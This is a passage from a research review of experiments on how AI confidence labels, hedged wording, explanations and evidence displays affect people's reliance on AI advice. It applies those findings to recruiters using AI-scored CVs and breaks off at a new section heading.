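*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) also divides the acceptance rate for right advice by the acceptance rate for wrong advice, which gives 3 for A (0.75/0.25) and 0.8 for B (0.50/0.625). A value of 1 would mean the person accepts right and wrong advice equally often.

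Scores out of 10 need a different measure, because people often move only part of the way toward the AI's score. If a recruiter gives a CV 5, sees an AI score of 8 and settles on 6, the weight of advice is (6 − 5)/(8 − 5), or one third. Whether the move was appropriate depends on the experts' reference rating. If that rating was 6, moving to 6 was right even though the AI's 8 was wrong.

All these measures require the person to answer before seeing the AI's answer. Recruiters often see the AI score first, so results from such experiments may not apply to them. The participants were also novices at the task in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

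### Confidence scores that changed behaviour but not accuracy

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early test in which 72 online workers predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and years of education. After 20 practice cases, they made their own prediction for each of 40 more, then chose between it and the model's. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

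Without the message, participants switched to the model's prediction about equally often at every level of confidence. With it, they switched more often when the model's confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch slightly less often when it was below 60%. The pattern was the same when participants had to decide whether to use the model's prediction without seeing it. So people followed the scores, which were a reliable guide to the model's accuracy, but the accuracy of the final decisions did not change detectably.

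The explanation the researchers offer is that people and the model found the same cases hard. Compare two strategies: always following the AI, and following it except when its confidence is low. If a share $s$ of cases has low confidence, and on those cases the person is right with probability $h$ and the AI with probability $a$, the second strategy changes accuracy by

$$s\,(h-a)$$

Suppose the AI has low confidence in a fifth of cases and is right on 55% of them. If a person takes over those cases, overall accuracy falls by 0.6 percentage points if they are right on 52% of them, and rises by 3 points if they are right on 70%. In the experiment, participants averaged 65% accuracy on their own and the model averaged 75%, and participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. There was little to gain on high-confidence cases either, because participants usually agreed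 with the model already.

The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding marital status from the model and telling them it was missing. This didn't change how often they switched, but the advantage was small, since leaving out marital status lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%. A recruiter may have a better one, such as knowing what a job title means at a particular firm or being able to phone the applicant. Without something like that, a recruiter who takes over a case because it is labeled "low" may judge it no better than the model did.

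### Labels that point the wrong way

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when confidence labels are wrong. They gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw an AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The researchers had scripted the AI's answers, ten right and ten wrong. In a pilot, people working alone got about 26% right.

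The label matched the advice on eight puzzles, with "high" on a right answer or "low" on a wrong one. It was reversed on seven puzzles and "medium" on the other five. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching labels (95% interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on those with reversed labels (0 to 4).

| Puzzles | Appropriate reliance | Automation bias | Conservatism bias | Usefulness rating (1 to 4) |
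|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching labels | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 2.21 |
| Reversed labels | 0.25 | 0.46 | 6.29 | 2.09 |
| All "high" | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 2.48 |
| All "medium" | 0.43 | 0.07 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| All "low" | 0.27 | 0.14 | 5.96 | 1.87 |

Automation bias is the ratio of how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice to how often they kept it. Conservatism bias is the ratio of how often people stuck to a wrong answer despite right advice to how often they corrected it. For both, a value above 1 means the mistake was more common than the good response. Appropriate reliance is the share of good responses, which here also include cases where everyone agreed and the participant's confidence moved in the right direction.

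Reversed labels did harm mainly by making people reject correct advice. When correct advice was labeled "low", participants who had started with a wrong answer kept it far more often than they corrected it. But when wrong advice was labeled "high", most participants who had started with the right answer still kept it.

The paper treats calibration and confidence level as two influences, but its design can't separate them. The only wrong answers labelled "high" are those on puzzles with reversed labels, so automation bias is 0.46 in both rows. The same overlap explains the other near-matches in the two bias columns. Participants accepted advice labelled "high" and rejected advice labelled "low", whether or not the label was right, and this one pattern accounts for the results.

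Participants also rated advice labeled "high" as more useful than advice labeled "low", by 0.61 points. Their ratings differed by only 0.12 points between matching and reversed labels. The researchers interpret this smaller difference as a sign that people partly sensed the mismatch, but some participants may have solved the puzzle themselves and seen that the advice was wrong.

The 2-point gain is close to a worst case, because few real systems would put "high" only on their errors. Everyone saw the same labels on the same puzzles, so the puzzles with matching labels may have differed in other ways. Every answer had a label, so the experiment doesn't show that good labels are better than none.

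### Labels that are ten points off

Miscalibration is usually milder, with stated confidence somewhat too high or too low throughout. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, ran two experiments on this, each with 126 people, who had to say whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Working alone, people were right about 65% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time, and its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

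Participants worked through ten photos with the AI, answered questions about it, and then worked through 30 more. In the first experiment, they never learned which answers were right. In the second, the researchers told each group at the start whether its AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave feedback during the first ten photos.

| AI's average confidence | Told about calibration? | Recognised the miscalibration | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Gain in accuracy (points) |
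|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 29% | 17% | 30% | 6.5 |
| 70% | No | – | 27% | 28% | 11.9 |
| 80% | No | 26% | 27% | 41% | 7.2 |
| 60% | Yes | 76% | 20% | 32% | 7.0 |
| 70% | Yes | – | 27% | 29% | 12.5 |
| 80% | Yes | 74% | 20% | 32% | 8.0 |

The switching rates for correct advice look low because they must include photos that participants had already got right, where they had no reason to switch. If participants had switched on only 27% of the photos they first got wrong, accuracy could not have risen by 12 points.

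Without help, only about a quarter of participants recognised that the AI was over- or underconfident, slightly fewer than if they had guessed among the three options. Most thought it was well calibrated. They had little way to tell, because they got no feedback and could only compare the AI's answers with their own. Feedback on ten photos would not have been enough either, because an AI that reports 80% confidence but is right 70% of the time would typically get seven right instead of eight. A 95% interval around 70% excludes 80% only after about 80 cases.

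The miscalibration still affected their decisions. Participants with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice more often, those with the underconfident AI accepted correct advice less often, and both groups improved their accuracy by about five points less than the group with calibrated scores. In the first experiment, trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, although their switch rates ranged from 40% to 70%.

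Telling participants that their AI was overconfident solved only part of the problem. They switched to wrong advice less often (32%, down from 41%), but they also switched to right advice less often (20%, down from 27%), and their accuracy gain hardly changed. Their trust in the AI's answers fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, even though the answers were as accurate as before.

Participants learned that the underconfident AI was right more often than its confidence percentages indicated, which was a reason to follow it more. Instead, their trust in its answers fell from 5.0 to 4.4, and they followed correct advice about as rarely as participants who had not been told. They seem to have distrusted the answers because the percentages were wrong. The second experiment combined the explanation with feedback, so it can't show which of the two lowered trust.

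Software can compensate for scores that are ten points too high by moving its threshold, but people who take the scores at face value make worse decisions. A developer who knows about the error should therefore correct the scores instead of adding a warning.

### Learning from feedback

With enough feedback, people can learn to correct some of these errors. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, recruited 200 people for an online experiment. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw which colour the AI thought was more numerous and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was right. They learned the answer immediately afterwards. The numbers of dots were equal, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

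The AI was right half the time in all four groups. In the standard group, a stated confidence of 50% best separated right answers from wrong ones. That threshold was 75% in the overconfident group and 25% in the underconfident group. In the reversed group, the AI was more likely to be right when its stated confidence was lower.

| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
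|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct almost completely for overconfidence and underconfidence, but they had much more trouble learning to correct for reversed confidence. In the reversed-confidence group, 44% of participants failed to exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

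Li and Steyvers explain the difference with a model of how people convert stated confidence $c$ into their own estimate $v$ that the AI is right:

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is general trust in the AI and $w$ is the weight a person gives to its stated confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the prediction error, the difference between the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if not) and $v$. At a stated 50%, the last term is zero, so only $b$ matters. At first, participants treated a stated 50% as roughly a 65% chance that the AI was right. By the end, the overconfident group treated it as about 13% and the underconfident group as about 92%.

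Correcting for over- or underconfidence mainly means changing $b$. Reversed confidence requires a negative $w$, so people have to give up the assumption that more confidence means a better answer. Those who learned to do this reached an average $w$ of −2.15. For those who didn't, $w$ ended near zero, so they had largely stopped using the confidence scores but hadn't learned to treat higher confidence as a sign of a worse answer.

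The conditions were ideal for learning, because an observer who knew the pattern could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time and the confidence scores had an AUROC above 0.99. The signals that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested on graded science answers had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.66. With labels that weak, scores marked "high" confidence are often wrong and scores marked "low" are often right even when the labels are working as intended, so users learn much less from each outcome.

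Recruiters also wait much longer for outcomes. They may find out months later how a new employee performs, and they never find out how the applicants they rejected would have performed. At ten hires a year, it would take eight years to collect the 80 or so cases needed to notice a ten-point error, and the model would have changed many times by then. The researchers didn't test delayed or missing feedback, but they expect it to make learning harder. An employer could give recruiters quicker feedback by having them practise on CVs that experts have already rated.

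### When users' own confidence follows the AI's

To use a label well, people have to compare it with their own chance of being right. They do consider their own confidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence people had before seeing the AI's answer lowered their odds of adopting a conflicting answer by about 42%. But the AI's confidence may come to influence how confident people are in themselves.

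Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people make 120 income predictions in three rounds of 40, first alone, then with an AI, then alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and its stated confidence averaged 80.4%. Participants stated their confidence in their own answer before they saw the AI's.

In the second round, participants' average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's. It was still closer in the third round than in the first, although the AI was gone. The effect was weaker among participants who got feedback after each answer, and their confidence in the third round did not differ significantly from the first. The AI's role made no detectable difference, whether it advised the participant, acted as an equal partner, or made the decision while the participant watched.

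Participants' accuracy stayed at about 64% as their confidence moved towards the AI's. In the second round, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence took them further from their true accuracy. More accurate participants were slightly more confident in the first round (a correlation of 0.17), but this link almost disappeared in the second and third rounds (0.06 and 0.03).

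Among participants who used the AI as an adviser, those with worse-calibrated confidence missed more correct advice and made less accurate final decisions. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the shift in confidence caused the errors. The experiment had only one level of AI confidence and no group that worked without an AI, so practice may account for some of the rise in confidence. Practice alone wouldn't explain why some very confident participants became less confident, but extreme averages tend to move towards the middle when people repeat a task. Adding a second AI with an average confidence of 60% would have made the test stronger.

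People's confidence in their final decisions shifts even more readily. When participants had an AI adviser, their confidence started an average of 7.9 points from the AI's average confidence and ended 3.0 points from it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Whether the AI's advice was correct had a smaller effect on their confidence. A recruiter who feels sure after seeing a "high" label may therefore only be repeating the label, and their second opinion adds little.

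### When the AI is better or worse than the user

Whether a confidence display helps can depend on the AI's accuracy. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, asked 135 people to identify objects in 192 distorted images each. The study varied whether the AI was less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. Some participants saw only the AI's top answer, while others saw up to 16 categories shaded by its confidence in each. All participants learned the correct answer after each image.

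| AI's accuracy | Effect of the display on the odds of switching | Effect on the odds of a right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than people | +56% | −23% |
| About the same | +41% | No significant effect |
| Better than people | −30% | +14% |

These are changes in odds, so the effects on accuracy are modest. If 70% of final answers would otherwise be right, a 14% increase in the odds brings that to about 73%, and a 23% decrease brings it to about 64%.

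People who saw the better AI's confidence followed it less and did better. The researchers suggest that the display showed them when they could safely keep an answer they were sure of. With the worse AI, the display led people to follow the AI more and do worse. An employer that judged the display by how often people accepted the AI's answer would therefore have preferred it only with the worse AI, where it did harm.

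The worse AI also had the worst-calibrated confidence scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether its low accuracy or its misleading scores caused the damage. The display also showed the AI's second and third choices, which may have given people ideas that the single answer did not.

### Why the results differ

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the experiments make different comparisons.

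| Experiment | Accuracy alone | Feedback in the main task | Comparison | Result for final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | People 65%, AI 75% | Yes | Calibrated scores or none | No detectable difference |
| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues | AI worse than, similar to or better than people | Yes | Confidence display or none | Lower, similar or higher |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | People 65%, AI 70% | No | Calibrated scores or scores ten points off | Gain about 5 points larger with calibrated scores |
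| Fregosi and colleagues | People about 26%, AI 50% | None described | Matching or reversed labels | Gain 18 points larger with matching labels |

The last two compare good labels with bad ones, and good labels clearly do better. The first two compare a label with no label, and the benefit is small at best. An employer deciding whether to add labels to a system without them should therefore expect far less than the 20-point gain on the logic puzzles.

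The 2020 study may also have been too small to detect a benefit. Each of its two groups had 36 people and made 1,440 decisions in total, so the study could easily have missed a gain of three points, about what the better AI's display produced in the image experiment.

The task limits how much any label can help. People working alone solved only about a quarter of the logic puzzles, so accepting the right advice could help them a lot. The income predictions left less room for improvement. People may also pay little attention to confidence in some tasks. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to an AI's answer in a question-answering task, and that its effect depended on the quality of the accompanying explanation.

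People also apply confidence labels loosely. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), 90 participants said they had used the AI's confidence scores, but only 27% of them described a cutoff below which they tended to distrust the AI. Two recruiters could treat the same "70% confident" label differently, and so could one recruiter on different days.

The quality of the label may matter most. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) varied label quality while keeping the AI's decisions the same. Their 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece and GPT-4.1 chose a piece that the person couldn't see. GPT-4.1 had chosen correctly only about 36% of the time. Participants decided whether to accept each choice or step in.

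| What the AI's message contained | Right choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with doubt expressed on about half the wrong choices | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with doubt expressed when the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |

In the second version, the researchers used the right answers to decide where to express doubt. This cut acceptance of wrong choices by about 21 points and hardly affected acceptance of right ones. No real system can do this, because it would need the right answers in advance. The third version, which a real system could use, relied on the model's own uncertainty. With it, participants did no better than with the description alone at telling right choices from wrong ones, and possibly worse. The doubt was worded the same way in both versions, but the model's uncertainty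 was a poor guide to its errors. Of the 42 choices it flagged, 29 (69%) were wrong, but about 64% of all its choices were wrong, so flags placed at random would have done nearly as well.

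## Does the form of the label, or the evidence beside it, change how people use it?

A recruiter can see the same uncertainty as a word, a number, a range or a sentence. Suppose the judge gives the legal officer's CV 6.4 out of 10, and the score belongs to the "medium" group from the calibration example, where 65% of scores were within one point of the experts' average.

| Form | What appears beside the 6.4 | What it conveys | What it loses |
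|---|---|---|---|
| Three-level label | "Medium confidence" | A quick ranking against other scores | How often "medium" scores are right |
| Words | "Probably about right" | A rough degree of confidence in everyday language | A fixed meaning, since people read "probably" differently |
| Percentage | "65% confident" | A number to compare with a threshold | What counts as right, and the uncertainty in the 65% itself (57% to 72%) |
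| Frequency | "In testing, about 2 in 3 scores like this were within one point of the experts' average" | Both the rate and what it refers to | Speed, for someone with 400 CVs to read |
| Range | "5.4 to 7.4" | The likely size of the error, and whether it crosses a cutoff of 6 | How often the experts' average falls outside the range |
| Hedged sentence | "I'm not sure, but this CV seems to deserve about 6.4" | A warning inside the answer, where it's hard to overlook | Any degree of doubt between sure and unsure |

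Ranges can mislead users if the display doesn't show how often they contain the experts' average. The range of 5.4 to 7.4 contains it for 65% of such scores. If the errors follow a normal curve, a 90% range would be 4.6 to 8.2. Both ranges describe the same uncertainty, but the second makes the score look much less dependable.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedged sentences in a preregistered experiment, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They had 404 people in the US answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft Copilot's and presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. Half of these answers were wrong.

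One group saw the AI's answers unchanged. For two other groups, a random half of the answers opened with an expression of doubt, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A fourth group had no AI.

| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer right | Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) |
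|---|---|---|---|
| AI without expressed doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person doubt ("I'm not sure") significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal doubt ("it's not clear") moved both in the same directions as first-person doubt did, but not significantly. The two wordings did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't show that first-person wording works better. The wordings did differ in how willing people were to use the system.

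Within each group, an exploratory analysis compares the share of final answers that were right with and without the expression of doubt.

| Wording | AI right: without doubt → with doubt | AI wrong: without doubt → with doubt |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% → 89.2% | 43.6% → 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% → 83.1% | 32.8% → 48.0% |

The impersonal wording had a larger effect than the first-person wording on answers that expressed doubt. The first-person wording may have made people warier of the whole system. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, people in the first-person group got 43.6% right, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw any doubt.

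Because the researchers assigned the doubt at random, it contained no information about which answers were wrong. It still helped because the AI was wrong so often. Let $a$ be the share of answers the AI gets right, $l$ the accuracy people lose when it doubts a right answer, and $g$ the accuracy they gain when it doubts a wrong one. Doubt at random then changes accuracy on those answers by

$$(1-a)\,g-a\,l$$

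With the figures above, random doubt leaves accuracy unchanged if the AI is right 74% of the time for the first-person wording, or 57% for the impersonal one. If the same effects held for a judge that is right 80% of the time, random doubt would lower accuracy by 0.7 points with the first-person wording and 6.3 points with the impersonal one. So hedging can't replace a signal that identifies likely errors.

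The wording also affected how people explained the doubt. About 21% of those who saw first-person doubt attributed it to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw the impersonal version. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information. A recruiter who sees "it's not clear" beside a CV score could similarly blame the candidate for the model's uncertainty.

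In *Combining Uncertainty Information With AI Recommendations Supports Calibration With Domain Knowledge*, people identified plants and animals in images with an AI's help. Those who also saw the probability of each possible label were significantly more accurate but not significantly more confident. The probabilities appeared both as numbers and visually, so the result doesn't favour either format.

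### How much to show, and what kind

Later experiments have tested more detailed descriptions of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic recommendations from an AI, accompanied by no uncertainty information, a moderate amount, or a large amount. Compared with no information, both amounts gave participants a more accurate idea of when the AI was reliable and improved the measure of mental effort. These two changes accounted for the effects on appropriate reliance.

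The researchers conclude that a moderate amount works best, but their analysis of the causes only weakly supports preferring it to the large amount. The large amount fell short on perceived transparency, which did not explain any of the effect on appropriate reliance.

A display could also state where the uncertainty comes from. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent randomness in the outcome, such as when equally good experts would give the same CV anything from 5 to 7. More examples of the same kind can't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, for example because its training data included few CVs from people who left the army for the law. More training examples could reduce it.

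In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) tested this distinction in two house-price experiments with 80 people each. Participants estimated a price, saw the AI's estimate as a range, and could then revise their own. The researchers measured weight of advice, treating the middle of the AI's range as its answer.

In the first experiment, half the participants were told that the range reflected randomness in the data, and the other half that it reflected gaps in the AI's knowledge. Both groups relied less on the AI as the ranges widened. The drop was somewhat steeper in the group told about knowledge gaps, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

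In the second, everyone saw a range for the total uncertainty, and half also saw separate labels for uncertainty from randomness and from ignorance, each running from "very low" to "very high". The average weight of advice was 0.48 without the labels and 0.45 with them, not a significant difference. Among people who saw the labels, the average weight fell from 0.88 when both kinds of uncertainty were very low to 0.18 when both were very high, and the two kinds had similar effects at every level. The labels made people reject the advice outright more often when uncertainty was high, though the evidence for this was clearer for randomness than for ignorance.

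These participants had completed a tutorial on the two kinds and passed a comprehension check, so a busy recruiter would probably pay even less attention to the distinction.

In the experiments, people whose own guess fell inside the AI's range moved much less towards its middle, and a wide range is more likely to include their guess. A recruiter who would give the legal officer's CV a 5 could take the 90% range of 4.6 to 8.2 as confirmation and barely change their score, even though the AI's score is 6.4.

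It is unclear whether moving less was a mistake, because the researchers did not measure whether people's reliance was appropriate or their final estimates more accurate. In the first experiment, they placed the true price about three quarters of the way from the middle of the range to one end, so moving to the middle was never exactly right.

### Explanations that people can check

*AI, Take the Wheel* describes a trivia tournament in which explanations seemed to matter more than confidence scores. Teams drawn from 23 experienced players first gave their own answer. They then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and chose a final answer. Over 1,440 decisions, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question.

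Confidence was a poor guide when players and AI disagreed. One researcher watched recordings of the matches and noted why teams revised their answers. Confidence was the reason for only 2.2% of the decisions, compared with 4.4% for explanations and 54.8% for agreement between the AIs. Teams were right in 52.3% of the decisions they based on confidence.

The 12% is a correlation, because nobody assigned the explanations at random. An AI may cite clues more often on questions that are easy for it. People also favored explanations with quotes, and the presence of quotes predicted their choices with 70% accuracy. But the best predictors of a correct answer were whether the AI had understood the question and whether its reasoning was coherent. Good grounding in the evidence was the only feature among the top six predictors of both people's choices and correct answers.

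When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams gave up a correct answer more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall. This matters for any system that shows scores from several models, because a recruiter who sees "three models agree" may be persuaded just as easily, even though models often share mistakes.

Controlled experiments support explanations less consistently. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer difficult questions with help from a fictional AI. They varied whether its answers came with an explanation and with clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

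People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did, and the researchers hadn't added the contradictions deliberately, so those three questions may have differed in other ways.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, which found that explanations raised confidence but not accuracy, also compared several kinds of help on visual puzzles, with 20 people in each group. Every group with an AI did much better than people working alone, but adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the AI's answer brought no significant improvement. People who saw written explanations corrected only 16% of the AI's errors, compared with 38% for those who saw probabilities, though the differences between the groups on this measure narrowly missed significance.

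The result was very different for questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI answered 60% of them correctly, and each group again had 20 people.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Final accuracy | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
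| Explanation by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Only the group that saw the AI's explanations was more accurate than the AI itself, which scored 60%. The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for correcting errors, so one set is probably a copying mistake, but the gap in accuracy is large.

The difference may be due to readers being able to check a verbal argument line by line against the question, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to verify. Scoring a CV is closer to the verbal task, because the recruiter can compare "has drafted contracts" with the applicant's own words. But each LSAT question has one right answer that follows from the text, whereas no argument proves that a line about contracts deserves 4 points rather than 3.

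### Explaining the doubt

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to explain why an AI is uncertain. In the study, 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Each verdict came with a certainty percentage, and participants could open the two documents behind it on the same screen. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

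One group read explanations of the uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents, and used the AI's verdict 52% of the time. A second group read explanations of the verdict and used it 58% of the time. A third saw only a restatement of the verdict and percentage, and used the verdict 54% of the time. The differences were not significant. The experiment had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect, but it could have missed a small one.

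People did respond to the percentage, using 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. But a bare percentage can be confusing. The AI judged one claim false "with 31% certainty", which on a true-or-false question could suggest that "true" was more likely.

Overall, participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. They reported relying on the documents more than on any other information, including the AI's explanations. Every group could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents improved decisions. Having access to them may also have made up for weak explanations.

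### Do people open the evidence?

A quotation can help recruiters only if they look at it. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 64% of the 208 participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

People open links to other websites much less often. According to Warren and colleagues, participants in the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues clicked at least one source 22% to 28% of the time. In the 2024 experiment on medical questions, participants clicked a link for 31% to 35% of the answers, but said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of them. Some had apparently read only the link titles. An employer should therefore log what recruiters open instead of asking them what they used.

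Putting the documents on the same screen probably explains part of the difference, but the experiments also used different tasks and measures. The click rates are percentages of answers, while the 64% is the percentage of people who opened everything.

Participants checked the documents less when they read an explanation. Among those who saw no real explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% of those who read an explanation of the uncertainty and 57% of those who read an explanation of the verdict. The researchers assigned the groups at random, so the explanations probably caused the drop. Some participants may have found the explanation sufficient. Relying on it saves time but hides errors if the explanation is inaccurate.

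None of this shows what people do under a recruiter's time pressure. Warren and colleagues set a limit of five minutes per claim, partly because people in early trials without a limit had concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. The whole session took about 30 minutes, so participants averaged less than four minutes per claim. Even at three minutes each, 400 CVs would take 20 hours. Opening a document also doesn't prove that someone read it, and when a short quotation is already visible, there is no click to record.

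### Choosing a display for CV scores

The best-supported choice is to put the evidence on the same screen as the score. For the legal officer's CV, the screen could show "Drafted and negotiated supplier contracts" and the lines around it beside the 4 points for contract drafting. Because explanations made people open fewer documents, it seems sensible to show the applicant's words first and the judge's reasoning only on request, though no experiment here tested that order.

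The evidence also supports marking doubt on individual scores, provided the marked scores are more likely to be wrong. It gives little reason to tell users whether the doubt comes from randomness or ignorance. A specific cause, such as "The CV doesn't mention managing staff; ask the applicant", may still be worth showing if the recruiter can act on it, but this advice is based on intuition.

So does the choice between a percentage and a three-level label. These experiments mostly compared one form of uncertainty with none, or with a different kind of help, so they don't show which form in the first table works best. A label with its tested frequency, such as "Medium: about 2 in 3 within one point", is quick to read and has a defined meaning, but recruiters might ignore everything after the first word.

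An employer can test this by randomly assigning recruiters to different displays and giving them CVs that experts have already rated. The main results would be how often recruiters accept right scores and how often they accept wrong ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 30% in the acceptance of wrong scores, the test needs about 350 decisions on wrong scores for each display. If 28% of scores are wrong, as in the calibration example, that means about 1,250 decisions per display. The test would need more if each recruiter makes many decisions, because one person's decisions tend to be alike.

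## How do recruiters respond to AI scores and their uncertainty?

A short search found no experiment that showed working recruiters a confidence label beside each candidate's score, so the evidence from hiring is indirect. It comes from a prototype that displays uncertainty, experiments in which people received AI advice without confidence labels, and one experiment in which recruiters knew how accurate their AI was overall. Many of the participants were students or members of the public.

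Researchers have designed two field experiments that vary how much recruiters and hiring managers learn about a candidate, but neither tests whether a confidence label helps. In *Better Together* (2025), every candidate takes an AI interview, but only some recruiters, chosen at random, see the resulting report. J-PAL's *Combining AI and Human Judgement to Improve Labor Market Matching*, a project description from a poverty research network, outlines a five-month pilot in which randomly chosen hiring managers receive reports comparing applicants with similar and dissimilar existing employees, to help them interpret the AI's output.

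### Ranks with probabilities

Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Humble AI in the real-world*, describe a prototype built by researchers at IBM, the recruitment software company Workable and Lancaster University. An ordinary screening system scores all the candidates for a job and shows the recruiter those with the highest scores. The prototype works out how easily that order could change:

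1. It hides randomly chosen features of a candidate's profile and has the existing system score what is left. Repeating this gives a set of possible scores for each candidate.
2. It draws one possible score for each candidate at random and ranks the candidates by those scores.
3. It repeats the draw many times and counts how often each candidate takes each rank.

This needs only the scoring system's outputs, so it works even if nobody can inspect the system itself. If $p_{ij}$ is the share of draws in which candidate $i$ takes rank $j$, the candidate's expected rank is

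$$\bar r_i=\sum_j j\,p_{ij}$$

The prototype also calculates the entropy of each candidate's ranks, in the same way as for repeated scores.

Suppose candidates A, B and C score 8, 7 and 6 on their full profiles. A's score falls to 5 in half of the runs that hide some features, while B's and C's scores never change.

| Candidate | Full score | Chance of 1st, 2nd, 3rd | Expected rank | Entropy | Variance of rank |
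|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 50%, 0%, 50% | 2.0 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| B | 7 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| C | 6 | 0%, 50%, 50% | 2.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |

Candidate B moves ahead of A, whose high score depended on features that were sometimes hidden. The ranks of all three candidates have the same entropy, which ignores how far apart the ranks are. The prototype therefore also computes the variance, which is highest for A. The ranks of B and C are uncertain only because A's score is uncertain.

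Recruiters can switch the uncertainty display on or off. When it is on, the main table lists candidates by expected rank, and a second table lists candidates with high entropy, who may need a manual review. Recruiters can choose what share of these uncertain candidates to see.

The researchers tried the method on real job specifications, assuming a pool of 1,000 candidates and a recruiter who looks at 50. They compared the ordinary and uncertainty-adjusted lists for 16 jobs. The reported similarity figures imply that the two lists shared only about 13 of the 50 candidates for a typical job, with a range from none to 41.

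Nair and colleagues take this as a reason for caution, since most candidates were indistinguishable once uncertainty was included. But hiding features could cause much of the change in scores. Hiding a legal officer's law degree, for example, removes a real qualification, so a lower score doesn't mean the original was wrong. The paper doesn't report how many features the method hides at a time, and nobody knows the true ranking of these candidates.

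In a simulation with a known true ranking, the researchers added random noise to the scores. Ranking candidates by their average rank over many draws came closer to the true ranking than using a single noisy score. Averaging should reduce random noise, but it can't remove a consistent bias, such as one against unconventional careers.

### When the model's doubt looks like the candidate's fault

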